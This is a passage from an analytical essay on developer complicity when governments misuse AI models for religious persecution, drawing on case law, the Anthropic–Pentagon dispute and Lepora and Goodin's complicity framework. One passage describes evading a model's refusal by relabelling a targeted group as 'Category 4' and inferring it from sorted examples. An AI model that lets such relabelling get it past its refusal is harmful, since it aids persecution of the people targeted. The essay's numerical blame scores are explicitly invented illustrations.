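*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) showed the limits of this protection. The studios' evidence suggested that nearly 90 per cent of the files available for sharing were copyrighted. Three justices thought the evidence of lawful use was too thin, while three others thought 10 per cent was about as much as Sony had shown. The Court did not have to settle this disagreement, because Grokster could be liable for promoting infringement whatever lawful uses its software had.

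A general-purpose AI model easily passes Sony's test, which helps the developer in variant A. But the test is based on what all buyers can do with a product, so it is little help in judging a seller who knows what one buyer is doing.

The result also depends on what counts as the product. The model in variant D passes if the product is the original model with some extra training, but it is hard to name a substantial lawful use if the product is the version that sorts people by sect. Hospitals might use it to plan chaplains' visits, but the ministry hasn't asked for that. It is better to judge what the engineers added, because otherwise a supplier could make any purpose-built tool look innocent by putting it inside a larger product. Cisco's alleged signature library, for example, would have been one part of ordinary security software.

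### A ladder of adaptation

AI developers can adapt a model in several ways, which bring their staff progressively closer to the customer's work.

| Adaptation | What the developer's staff have to learn | Government example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Nothing about the customer | The ChatGPT user who wanted help with a Uyghur warning system |
| Configuration | Which data, tools and permissions the customer wants | The segregated area reported in Microsoft's cloud for Israel's Unit 8200 |
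| Relaxed restrictions | Which normally forbidden use the customer wants | Anthropic's exceptions for intelligence analysis |
| Training on the customer's data | What the customer counts as a right answer | OpenAI's work on Icelandic with Iceland's government |
| Engineers placed with the customer | How the customer works from day to day | OpenAI's security-cleared staff on its Pentagon contract |

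Anthropic announced in 2024 that selected government agencies could use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, as an exception to its general policy, but it kept its bans on uses such as censorship and disinformation. In 2023 OpenAI worked with Iceland's government to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, with volunteers helping to correct the model's answers. Few people would object to that work, although it involved a high degree of adaptation.

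The ladder is a fair guide to what a developer knows, because engineers who work beside the customer's staff learn more than someone who sets permissions from a distance. But it is a poor guide to how much a developer contributes, because a manager who lifts a restriction so that the model will classify prisoners by faith may do more harm in a minute than engineers do in a month of training it on the ministry's filing codes.

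Relaxing a restriction can also reveal the most about the developer's attitude, because the developer had already judged the restricted use to be wrong or dangerous and someone then decided to allow it for this customer. An exception can have a good reason, as when a hospital needs frank answers about poisons, but the developer should be able to say what it was.

### When the model does the tailoring

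Someone at the developer normally has to decide to make each of these adaptations, apart from supplying the standard model. But a general-purpose model adapts its help to every request without such a decision. Suppose a clerk describes the sect's greetings, festivals and dress, pastes in fifty seized letters that the police have already sorted, and asks for a program to sort the rest. The model writes a program custom-made for this ministry and this sect, yet the developer can truthfully say that the clerk used the same model as everyone else, as Cisco says of its equipment.

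If tailoring means that the supplier's staff decided to adapt the product, the marker misses some of the most specific help a developer gives. If it means any close fit between the help and the user's purpose, nearly every answer is tailored, and the developer in variant A looks as bad as the one in variant D.

Tailoring can increase a supplier's contribution to a wrong, and it can be evidence of what the supplier knew or wanted, but these should be judged separately. Suppose a burglar uses a self-service machine to copy a key. The machine cuts the key to fit a particular lock, so the company that runs it contributes as much to the burglary as a locksmith would. But a locksmith might have noticed that the customer brought a photograph instead of a key, whereas nobody at the company saw it. Automatic tailoring by an AI product similarly increases the developer's contribution without being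 evidence of what the developer knew or wanted.

Once the developer finds out, as in variant B, having sold a standard product is no longer much of an excuse, because the product the clerks receive isn't standard.

Automatic tailoring also helps developers prevent misuse, because users usually have to give specific information to get specific help. A request for a program that finds members of a named sect makes the purpose clear, and a developer can train its model to refuse such requests without knowing who sends them. This won't stop a careful clerk, who can call the believers "Category 4" and give the model sorted letters from which it can infer what the category means. But it should stop careless clerks, with little inconvenience to honest users.

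Some developers let customers train a custom version of a model by uploading their own examples, in a process that software can run without an engineer. If developers were blamed only for their engineers' work, they would have an incentive to move persecutors onto these services, where no engineer would see the data. Developers should therefore have to make the basic checks a competent engineer would have made, such as looking at what categories the examples use. A developer that makes these checks has a good excuse if the customer hid the purpose well.

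### The engineers in variant D

The tailoring in variant D adds little to what the company knows, because it knew of the persecution when it signed the contract, as in C. But the engineers learn of it too, through the tailoring. The company could try to keep this from them by labelling the examples "Group 1" and "Group 2". That might excuse an engineer who had no reason to ask what the groups were, but not the manager who chose the labels.

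The contribution grows much more. Suppose the ministry has records on 10 million citizens, of whom 100,000 belong to the sect. The standard model finds 70 per cent of the believers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. The custom version finds 95 per cent and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent.

| | Standard model | Custom version |
|---|---|---|
| Believers flagged | 70,000 | 95,000 |
| Other people flagged | 198,000 | 49,500 |
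| Share of flagged people who are believers | 26% | 66% |

The custom version spares 148,500 people a false accusation, and the developer might say so in its defense. Crude systems do real harm. According to Kang, Landasoft's engineers in Xinjiang had to rush to fix a software bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people wrongly classed as high-risk. But the custom version also exposes 25,000 more believers and lets the police waste far less time on everyone else. A developer that wanted only to protect bystanders could refuse to sort anyone.

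The tailoring also makes it much harder for the developer to deny that it shares the ministry's purpose. In variant C, the developer can say that it would be equally content if the ministry used the model only for passports. In variant D, its engineers count each believer the model misses as an error and change the model until it misses fewer. Even if they feel no hostility towards the sect and want only to finish the job, that job is to find its members. A court that followed the Second Circuit's reasoning about IBM might still find knowledge but not shared purpose, though it would have to overlook the fact that the engineers succeed only if the ministry can identify the people it means to persecute.

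## Who may decide that a customer is a persecutor?

Nobody can be complicit in a persecution that isn't happening. The imagined ministry is easy to judge because the example stipulates that it jails people for their faith. Real governments rarely admit this. China described its mass detention camps in Xinjiang as vocational training centres. The complaint in the Cisco case, as summarised by the Ninth Circuit, alleged that the Communist Party ran a violent campaign against Falun Gong that the Chinese state did not officially sanction, although state officials took part. A developer's contact at a ministry will probably say that the detainees are terrorists or tax evaders, and someone has to decide whether to believe him.

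### Courts, UN bodies, governments and developers

Courts test evidence most thoroughly, but they are slow. The Falun Gong plaintiffs sued in 2011 over work that allegedly began about ten years earlier, and their case ended in 2026 without a trial. By 2009, the New York Times had estimated that at least 2,000 practitioners had died under torture. A supplier that waited for a judgment would have kept supplying the police throughout.

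Criminal courts can act on weaker evidence before they reach a verdict. Judges at the International Criminal Court issue an arrest warrant if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone committed a crime, but convict only if they have no reasonable doubt. Even a warrant can take years. The court issued warrants for the Taliban's supreme leader and chief justice, on suspicion of persecuting women and girls, in July 2025, almost four years after the Taliban returned to power.

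UN bodies can investigate without a defendant, but governments sit on some of them. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. That October the Human Rights Council, whose members are governments, voted 19 to 17 against debating the situation.

The developer's own government can move faster. The United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese police bodies and companies over Xinjiang in October 2019, almost three years before the UN assessment. But governments also use such lists against trade rivals and tend to spare their allies, so a customer's absence from a list doesn't show that it is innocent.

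| Who decides | Speed | Evidence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Years, often after the harm | Witnesses and documents that both sides can challenge | High, where judges are independent |
| UN bodies | Months to years | Interviews, satellite images and records, often without access to the country | Broad mandate, but members may protect one another |
| Home government | Days to years | Secret intelligence as well as public reports | Answers to its own voters, not to the victims |
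| Developer | Hours to weeks | Prompts, contracts and bills, but little of what happens afterwards | Nobody elected it, and the customer pays it |

The developer has the least to decide, although it looks like the worst judge in the last column. A court decides whether to imprison someone, and a government decides whom all its companies may trade with. A developer decides only whether to keep providing its own service, as Microsoft did when it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions. It needs to know whether this customer is using this service to deprive a group of its rights, not whether the whole regime is inhuman in Margalit's sense.

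### Should companies supply whatever the law allows?

Some people think even this is too much for a private company to decide, because voters can remove a minister but not a chief executive. A company also sees only fragments of what its customer is doing, and its managers may mistake their own political views for human rights principles. If every supplier of software, fuel and telephones applied its own foreign policy, governments could not plan. These critics would rather have legislatures set the limits and companies sell whatever the law permits.

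Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, applies this reasoning to the armed forces in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because the military then can't be sure that the system will work when needed.

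This argument is strong where voters can change the law, courts can enforce it, and the people the government targets can vote and go to court. It fails in the ministry's country, where the government that persecutes the sect also writes the law. China declared Falun Gong organisations illegal in 1999, so arresting their members enforced Chinese law. The 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal ruled out this defence by making persecution a crime whether or not it broke the law of the country where it happened.

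Intermediate cases are harder. A democracy can persecute a minority that is too small to win elections, and its courts may take years to intervene. A developer there has good reason to give the law more weight, because opponents can still challenge it, but not to treat it as settling whether a customer is a persecutor.

It also matters which country's law the contract refers to. A developer might agree to "any lawful use" thinking of its own country's law, while a foreign ministry reads the phrase as referring to the ministry's own decrees.

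### Cisco's export licences

After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the US Congress suspended licences for exporting crime-control equipment to China. Cisco has maintained that American export rules permitted the networking equipment it sold there. It could argue that a court should not hold the seller responsible, because the elected government had already decided what China could buy.

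The Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead anyway. It held that no foreign-policy or separation-of-powers concerns should prevent victims from suing accomplices. Judge Morgan Christen thought the majority had analysed accomplice liability carefully, but she would have dismissed the main claims because they concerned abuses by Chinese officials against Chinese nationals in China. The U.S. Supreme Court later ended the suit by ruling that only Congress could create such a right to sue.

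As a moral argument, the export defence is weak. Export rules mostly classify goods and destinations. An official who allows the sale of a router has not considered whether its maker should also write software signatures to detect Falun Gong activity or train the officers hunting its members, as Cisco allegedly did. Permission would count for much more if the company had described that work to the government and the government had approved it. Even then, the approval would only be evidence that the company acted in good faith, and the believers would still have a complaint against both the company and the government.

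### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

An American dispute in 2026 tested who may decide whether a customer is a persecutor when that customer is the developer's own government. The argument was about future uses, and nobody had found that the government was persecuting anyone.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon told the company in autumn 2025 to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

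Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said no supplier would have a veto over his department. Another official, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception during an operation. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

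Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed in March.

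Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, which reached different results under different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also thought Hegseth had misused a law meant to counter sabotage by adversaries, but she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

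On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority read a broader 2018 law as covering anyone who might, even with good intentions, manipulate a product so that it stops performing a function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

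On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's earlier appeal in the California case was also still open in October (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

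Neither court decided whether the two limits were wise. Both accepted that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, so the dispute was about what else it could do to a company that refused. This matters to any developer that may have to refuse a government, because few managers will turn down a ministry on uncertain evidence if their company can also lose all its business with other contractors.

The Pentagon is right not to want to have to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. A short list of banned uses, agreed in advance, is much less intrusive. It also lets a developer avoid accusing its customer of anything. A rule against sorting people by religion applies to every ministry, so the developer can enforce it without deciding whether a particular ministry is decent or cruel.

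### Albanese's list of companies

Francesca Albanese is the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. The Human Rights Council appoints her as an independent expert, and she doesn't speak for the UN as a whole. Her June 2025 report, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, named more than 60 companies as supporting Israeli settlements or the war in Gaza. She wrote that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon gave almost all of Israel's government access to cloud and AI technology. She also named IBM, for its work on a population database, and Palantir. She said there were reasonable grounds to believe that Palantir had supplied predictive policing technology and military software.

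Israel's mission in Geneva called Albanese's report legally groundless, defamatory and an abuse of her office. About 15 companies had replied to her, but their answers were not made public. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin called the report biased and misleading after employees discussed it. Palantir has denied any part in two Israeli targeting programs, Lavender and Gospel. Microsoft had already published its May review, which found no evidence of harm. In July the US government imposed sanctions on Albanese, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, complained that she had sent threatening letters to American companies.

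A manager at one of these companies could not have settled whether Israel was committing genocide. The International Court of Justice had been considering that accusation since December 2023 and had not ruled. But the report also contained narrower claims about which company supplied which service to which body, and a company can check those against its own contracts and bills. A company that dismissed the whole report because of its title would be ignoring the claims it is best placed to investigate.

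A manager should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, treats the genocide as a fact and cites a later report by Albanese. His article may be right, but having both documents doesn't give a company two independent sources.

### How much evidence each step needs

The evidence a developer needs should depend on what it plans to do. It should not need more proof to suspend a software account than judges need to order an arrest, but it should have more than one flagged conversation before publicly calling a government a persecutor.

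Suppose *p* is the chance that the customer is using the service for persecution, *C* is the harm done by taking a step against an innocent customer, and *H* is the harm done by failing to take it against a guilty one. The step is worth taking if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* must exceed *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). The values of *C* and *H* below are invented, and only their ratio affects this threshold.

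| Step | Cost if the customer is innocent | Cost of not acting if it is guilty | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs and ask questions | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Pause the suspect work | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| End the contract | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Accuse the customer publicly | 9 | 1 | 90% |

A developer needs little evidence to pause a customer's service, because it can undo the pause in a minute. Continuing could help imprison a believer for a year, and that year can't be given back. A public accusation needs more evidence. The developer has already stopped helping by then, so staying quiet a little longer usually does less damage than a false accusation, which could ruin innocent officials and make the next true one easier to dismiss.

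These thresholds work reasonably well on the earlier classifier example. An unflagged account at the ministry had a 1.2 per cent chance of being used against the sect, which is enough to justify a closer look. A public account flagged by both the classifier and a human reviewer had a 47 per cent chance, which is enough for a pause but not quite enough for a permanent ban.

A 99.6 per cent chance that the flagged ministry account was used against the sect isn't enough to justify a public accusation, because the figure rests only on a program's output and a guess that a fifth of the ministry's accounts were used that way. If the true share were one in a thousand, the same flag would give a chance of only about 49 per cent. Before accusing the ministry, the developer should also have evidence that outsiders can examine, such as detention orders that match its own logs, and should let the ministry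 respond.

A government could abuse the low threshold for a pause, because a 10 per cent suspicion is easy to create. It could accuse a minority's own charity of persecution to get the charity's accounts frozen. The developer can limit the damage by pausing only the disputed task, setting a date for a decision and requiring at least one claim that it can check. If the service helps to run a hospital, wrongly pausing it might do nine times as much harm, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent.

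A developer could also use a high threshold for public accusation as an excuse to hide evidence. It may have the only copy of a clerk's requests, so it should preserve the records when it pauses the service and be ready to give them to a court or UN investigators long before it is sure enough to accuse anyone itself.

The ministry may still insist that the sect is a terrorist organisation. The developer can't investigate every believer, but it can check the reason listed for each arrest in the detention orders. If the only reason is that the person attended prayers, the developer doesn't need anyone else to rule that the ministry is a persecutor before it stops writing the orders.

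## How do the factors combine in one judgement?

Even when everyone agrees that the ministry is a persecutor, its supplier may know a great deal but contribute little, or contribute a great deal unknowingly. Judging the supplier means considering both its knowledge and its contribution. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin have developed an unusually detailed method for doing this.

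### Four factors and a formula

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make blame for an act of complicity depend on four factors:

- **Badness.** How bad is the wrong that the principal commits?
- **Responsibility.** Did the contributor act voluntarily? Did it know, or could and should it have known, that its act would contribute and that the principal was doing wrong?
- **Contribution.** How much did the act add to the wrong, or how much might it have added?
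- **Shared purpose.** How far did the contributor want what the principal wanted?

Badness refers to the wrong, not to how much blame the wrongdoer deserves. In one of their examples, Sam makes Jim kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress, so Sam deserves more blame. By the same reasoning, a clerk whose superiors threatened him might deserve little blame for a detention order, but that would not make a company that assisted him freely any less blameworthy.

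Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their account as an explicit formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A contributor with no responsibility, such as a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, gets no blame. A contributor that shares none of the principal's purpose can still deserve blame, because the first term doesn't depend on purpose. Lepora and Goodin disagree here with Kutz, who looks for an intention to take part. They point out that someone who gives money to a Boy Scout has contributed to the troop's project without joining the troop. Similarly, a developer that only wants to sell subscriptions can contribute to a persecution without joining it.

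The second term of the formula has two flaws. It ignores badness, so fully sharing a shoplifter's aims adds as much to the score as fully sharing a murderer's. It also ignores contribution, so someone who only cheers from a distance would get a positive score, although Lepora and Goodin say complicity requires at least a potential causal contribution. It would be better to multiply shared purpose by badness too, and to use the formula only for people who contribute. Neither change affects the scores for the ministry's supplier, because badness is 1 in all four variants and the supplier always contributes something.

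### Scoring the four variants

The scores below are invented. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, so the highest possible total is 2.

| Variant | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the developer does not notice | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| B: it discovers the clerks and keeps serving them | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| C: it signs a contract knowing of the persecution | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 |
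| D: it also trains a version that sorts by sect | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.30 |

The developer in variant A gets a responsibility score of 0.1 on the assumption that it left out a safeguard that would have been easy to add. If it had taken every reasonable precaution, its score and its blame would both be zero. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) likewise argues that developers of non-military AI can reduce or even eliminate their responsibility for its use in conflicts by acting on the outcomes they can reasonably foresee.

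Responsibility rises to 0.8 in B because the developer has read the clerks' requests, but it stays below 1 because the developer can't see what officials do with the answers. C gets the same score because that developer also knows about the persecution but can't follow every document. In D, the engineers know exactly what their addition is for.

Lepora and Goodin divide contribution into six elements and, according to Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, suggest taking a weighted average of them. The contribution totals used above weight the six elements equally and are based on the following scores.

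| Element of contribution | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the wrong depends on the help | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| How close the help is to the wrong | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| How hard the help is to undo | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| How often the supplier gives it | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The supplier's part in planning | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| How far supplier and customer respond to each other | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
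| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A and B score low on the first row because a free model could write most of the same documents. C scores higher on the last row because the developer's staff solve the ministry's technical problems. D scores high on the third row because the ministry keeps its list of believers even if it later loses access to the model.

D gets 0.5 for shared purpose because its engineers have taken on the ministry's task, whatever they feel about the sect. Reagle would go further and call consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people co-principals, who commit the wrong together with the regime. That seems right for consultants who adopt the regime's plan as their own. Engineers who build the sorting tool and never see a detention order are a less clear case, but the formula at least gives them a much higher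 score than the other suppliers.

Changing the scores shows which parts of the ranking are secure.

| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.30 |
| A's developer should have noticed (responsibility 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.30 |
| The clerks in A and B do most of their work with the model (contribution 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.30 |
| The ministry in C uses the contract mainly for passports (contribution 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.30 |
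| D's engineers share none of the ministry's purpose | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

B always comes out worse than A, because they differ only in responsibility. D stays at the top unless its contribution falls to 0.32 or below and the shared purpose also disappears. The order of B and C is much less certain. Their responsibility scores are equal, so whichever developer contributes more comes out worse, and a contract doesn't necessarily contribute more than a few busy accounts.

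### Weighing, a sliding scale or a veto

A score doesn't determine what the developer may do, because that depends on how the factors and any good the supply does combine in a decision.

The most flexible approach weighs the blame for complicity against the benefits of supplying the customer. In variant B, almost no benefit offsets the blame score of 0.16, because closing the clerks' accounts would not harm any honest user. In C, the contract might also speed up passports for thousands of people. If that benefit were worth 0.4 on the same scale, it would outweigh the blame score of 0.32, and the contract would be permissible. This approach would then excuse the developer in C but condemn the one in B, even though B's score is lower.

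A sliding scale leaves out the benefits and lets more of one factor make up for less of another, as the U.S. Supreme Court did with knowledge and assistance in *Taamneh*. Suppose a court sets the threshold for complicity at 0.2 for responsibility times contribution. A developer with a responsibility of 0.8 then needs a contribution of 0.25, so the developer in C exceeds the threshold and the one in B falls just short. The developer in A, with a responsibility of only 0.1, could never reach it, because it would need a contribution of 2, which is above the maximum.

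A veto rule forbids supply when the factors reach some threshold, whatever the benefits. Margalit's ban on rotten compromises is one example. For a wrong as grave as persecution, the rule might forbid supply whenever responsibility is at least 0.5 and contribution is at least 0.1.

| Structure | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Wrong, since nothing outweighs the blame | Permissible if the benefits exceed 0.32 |
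| Sliding scale with a line at 0.2 | Below the line | Above the line |
| Veto on knowing and more than trivial help | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last two verdicts depend on the choice of threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 on the sliding scale, both developers would count as complicit. With a veto that began at a contribution of 0.3, B would not.

The sliding scale suits courts, which have to decide whether to punish and can reasonably leave some blameworthy conduct unpunished. The veto is better for a manager deciding whether to supply the ministry. Weighing requires her to estimate how much her product helps the police and how much it helps everyone else, and her company makes money if she errs in favor of supplying. Under the veto, she has to judge whether she knows about the persecution and whether her product contributes materially to it, which are easier questions to answer honestly.

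Lepora and Goodin would resist a veto without exceptions. Hugo Slim, reviewing their book in 2013, expects some readers to find them too liberal for this reason and to want absolute limits on dealing with particular regimes. Lepora and Goodin's best evidence against such limits is a case in which the contributors were trying to save lives.

### Aid in the Rwandan refugee camps

In 1994 the Rwandan army and its allies murdered between 500,000 and a million people in about 100 days, most of them from the Tutsi minority. More than two million people, mainly Hutu, then fled to neighbouring countries. The defeated army and its militias went with them and took control of many of the refugee camps. Lepora and Goodin describe how these forces diverted aid, recruited fighters, killed opponents and used the refugees as a human shield.

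Aid agencies made this easier. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, hired 300 people to improve security but let the camp leader choose them. It also asked for lists of people entitled to food. Militia leaders compiled the lists, which gave them a simple way to steal supplies. Lepora and Goodin think the decisive mistake came at the start, when the agencies set up the camps without separating fighters from civilians. Separating them later was practically impossible.

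The aid agencies could hardly claim ignorance for long. According to MSF's *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (2025), militiamen attacked 200 refugees on 23 August 1994 as they prepared to go home. Two days later, UNHCR described the camps in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as in a "virtual state of war". MSF recounts that aid organisations in Zaire unsuccessfully asked the UN Security Council that autumn for an international police force to separate the refugees from the killers. The organisations then had to choose between strengthening the killers' hold on the camps and abandoning people in extreme distress.

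Lepora and Goodin conclude that the agencies were complicit, because they knowingly gave help that strengthened the militias' control of the refugees. The agencies were not complicit in the genocide, which was already over. But complicity doesn't settle whether they acted wrongly overall, which also depends on the good they did and the alternatives they had. In July 1994, cholera struck Goma camp, where 850,000 refugees were living. Lepora and Goodin think medical and logistical help at the height of that epidemic was justified even though it also helped the militias. They argue that at other times agencies should refuse to help if the harm they would contribute to exceeds the good they would do.

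Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, explain that calling a contributor complicit in such situations still means it has a case to answer, and must challenge the wrong, reduce its own part or at least justify what it does. An agency that denied any complicity because it meant well would have no reason to keep looking for a way to feed people without also feeding the militias.

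### Could a developer claim the same justification?

A developer could say that it, too, stays in a bad place to do some good. Slim mentions Oskar Schindler, a businessman for whom this was true. Schindler dealt with Nazis and contributed to Germany's war effort, but he also protected many Jews from the Holocaust, and the people he saved could confirm that he had.

The developer in variant C has a much weaker claim than the aid workers. The refugees whom the militias abused also received the food and medicine, so for them the help could outweigh the harm. The ministry's contract shortens the passport queue for other people while the police jail believers, who never agreed to be harmed for that convenience. Aid workers also could treat refugees with cholera only in camps that the militias controlled, whereas a developer can often serve the passport office without serving the police. If the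 ministry insisted on a single system for both when it signed, the developer made a mistake like UNHCR's by accepting an arrangement that would make separation difficult later.

The justification could hold in an emergency. Suppose cholera breaks out in the ministry's detention centres, doctors there use the model to treat the prisoners, and the ministry threatens to take it away from them unless the police keep it too. Continuing to supply both for a few weeks might then be right, and the veto should allow an exception for help that protects the victims from something worse. But the developer would have to show that the doctors could not manage with a free model, which would be hard to do if it also argued that the police would easily find a substitute if it left.

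### Are the scores too precise, and do they count tailoring twice?

Responsibility can't be measured precisely, and Lepora and Goodin offer their formula as a heuristic for making decisions. Lawford-Smith finds the framework hard to apply and declines to give consumers a numerical score. Slim calls it "a bit clunky" but expects it to help people think through their options.

The original ranking doesn't depend on the numbers, because each variant scores at least as high as the one before it on every factor. Any method in which more responsibility, contribution or shared purpose increases the blame will put the variants in the same order. The numbers don't show, however, that C is exactly twice as bad as B.

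The choice between multiplying and averaging the factors matters when one supplier is worse on one factor and better on another. Suppose a careless supplier scores 0.2 for responsibility and 0.9 for contribution, while a knowing supplier scores 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying gives 0.18 and 0.24, so the knowing supplier looks worse. Averaging gives 0.55 and 0.5, so the careless supplier looks worse. A good reason to multiply is that averaging would blame a supplier that had no responsibility at all. But when a reasonable change in method changes the verdict, it's more honest to call the two suppliers about equally bad.

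Another objection is that tailoring raises all three of D's scores, so the formula may count the same act three times. The total is 0.98 higher in D than in C. Raising responsibility from 0.8 to 1 accounts for 0.08 of that, the larger contribution for 0.40 and shared purpose for 0.50. Counting an act under several headings is fair if it had several effects, as a driver who speeds through a red light has done two dangerous things. The tailoring in D affected all three factors.

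It would be unfair to infer a shared purpose only from the developer's customisation of the product, and then add it to a contribution score that already includes planning and responsiveness. A reader who suspects that this has happened can set shared purpose to zero, which leaves D at 0.80. Removing planning and responsiveness from the averages changes little, because D's contribution is then 0.825 and C's is 0.45. These adjustments affect how far D is ahead of C, but D is still worse.

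### Is blame the wrong tool?

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young would question whether to focus on blame at all. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) considers clothes made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and each firm could say that competition forced it to keep costs down. Young calls the result structural injustice because it comes from many people pursuing ordinary goals under accepted rules. Usually nobody can trace a particular worker's suffering to a particular shopper.

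She distinguishes two models of responsibility. The liability model assigns blame for a harm to whoever caused it by a voluntary and informed act. Under her social connection model, which is mainly forward-looking, everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even those who don't deserve blame. Blaming one factory does little if two more open elsewhere, and convicting a factory manager can make everyone else feel innocent.

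Some writers think blame extends further than Young does. Lawford-Smith applies Lepora and Goodin's framework to the same shoppers and argues that many of them are complicit, partly because each purchase has some chance of triggering another order. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) objects that Young's model plays down the culpability of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so helped to continue the Iraq war. A developer could similarly misuse Young's model to play down its own culpability, by describing its contract with the ministry as one small part of a global market.

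Young's own text gives the developer little support. She separates structural injustice from "the willfully repressive policies of a state" and says she doesn't want to replace the liability model. The ministry's persecution has a principal who gives orders, and in variants B, C and D the supplier can trace its help to particular people and work. Blame is therefore a suitable way to judge those suppliers.

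Young's model is much more useful for variant A and for the industry as a whole. Where many developers together make persecution easier, blaming each company for its own small share would miss most of the problem. Developers could tackle it together, for example by warning one another about accounts they have closed for persecution, or by agreeing not to sign contracts that prevent them from suspending service. On Young's model, they all share a responsibility to try, even those that have never had a persecutor as a customer.
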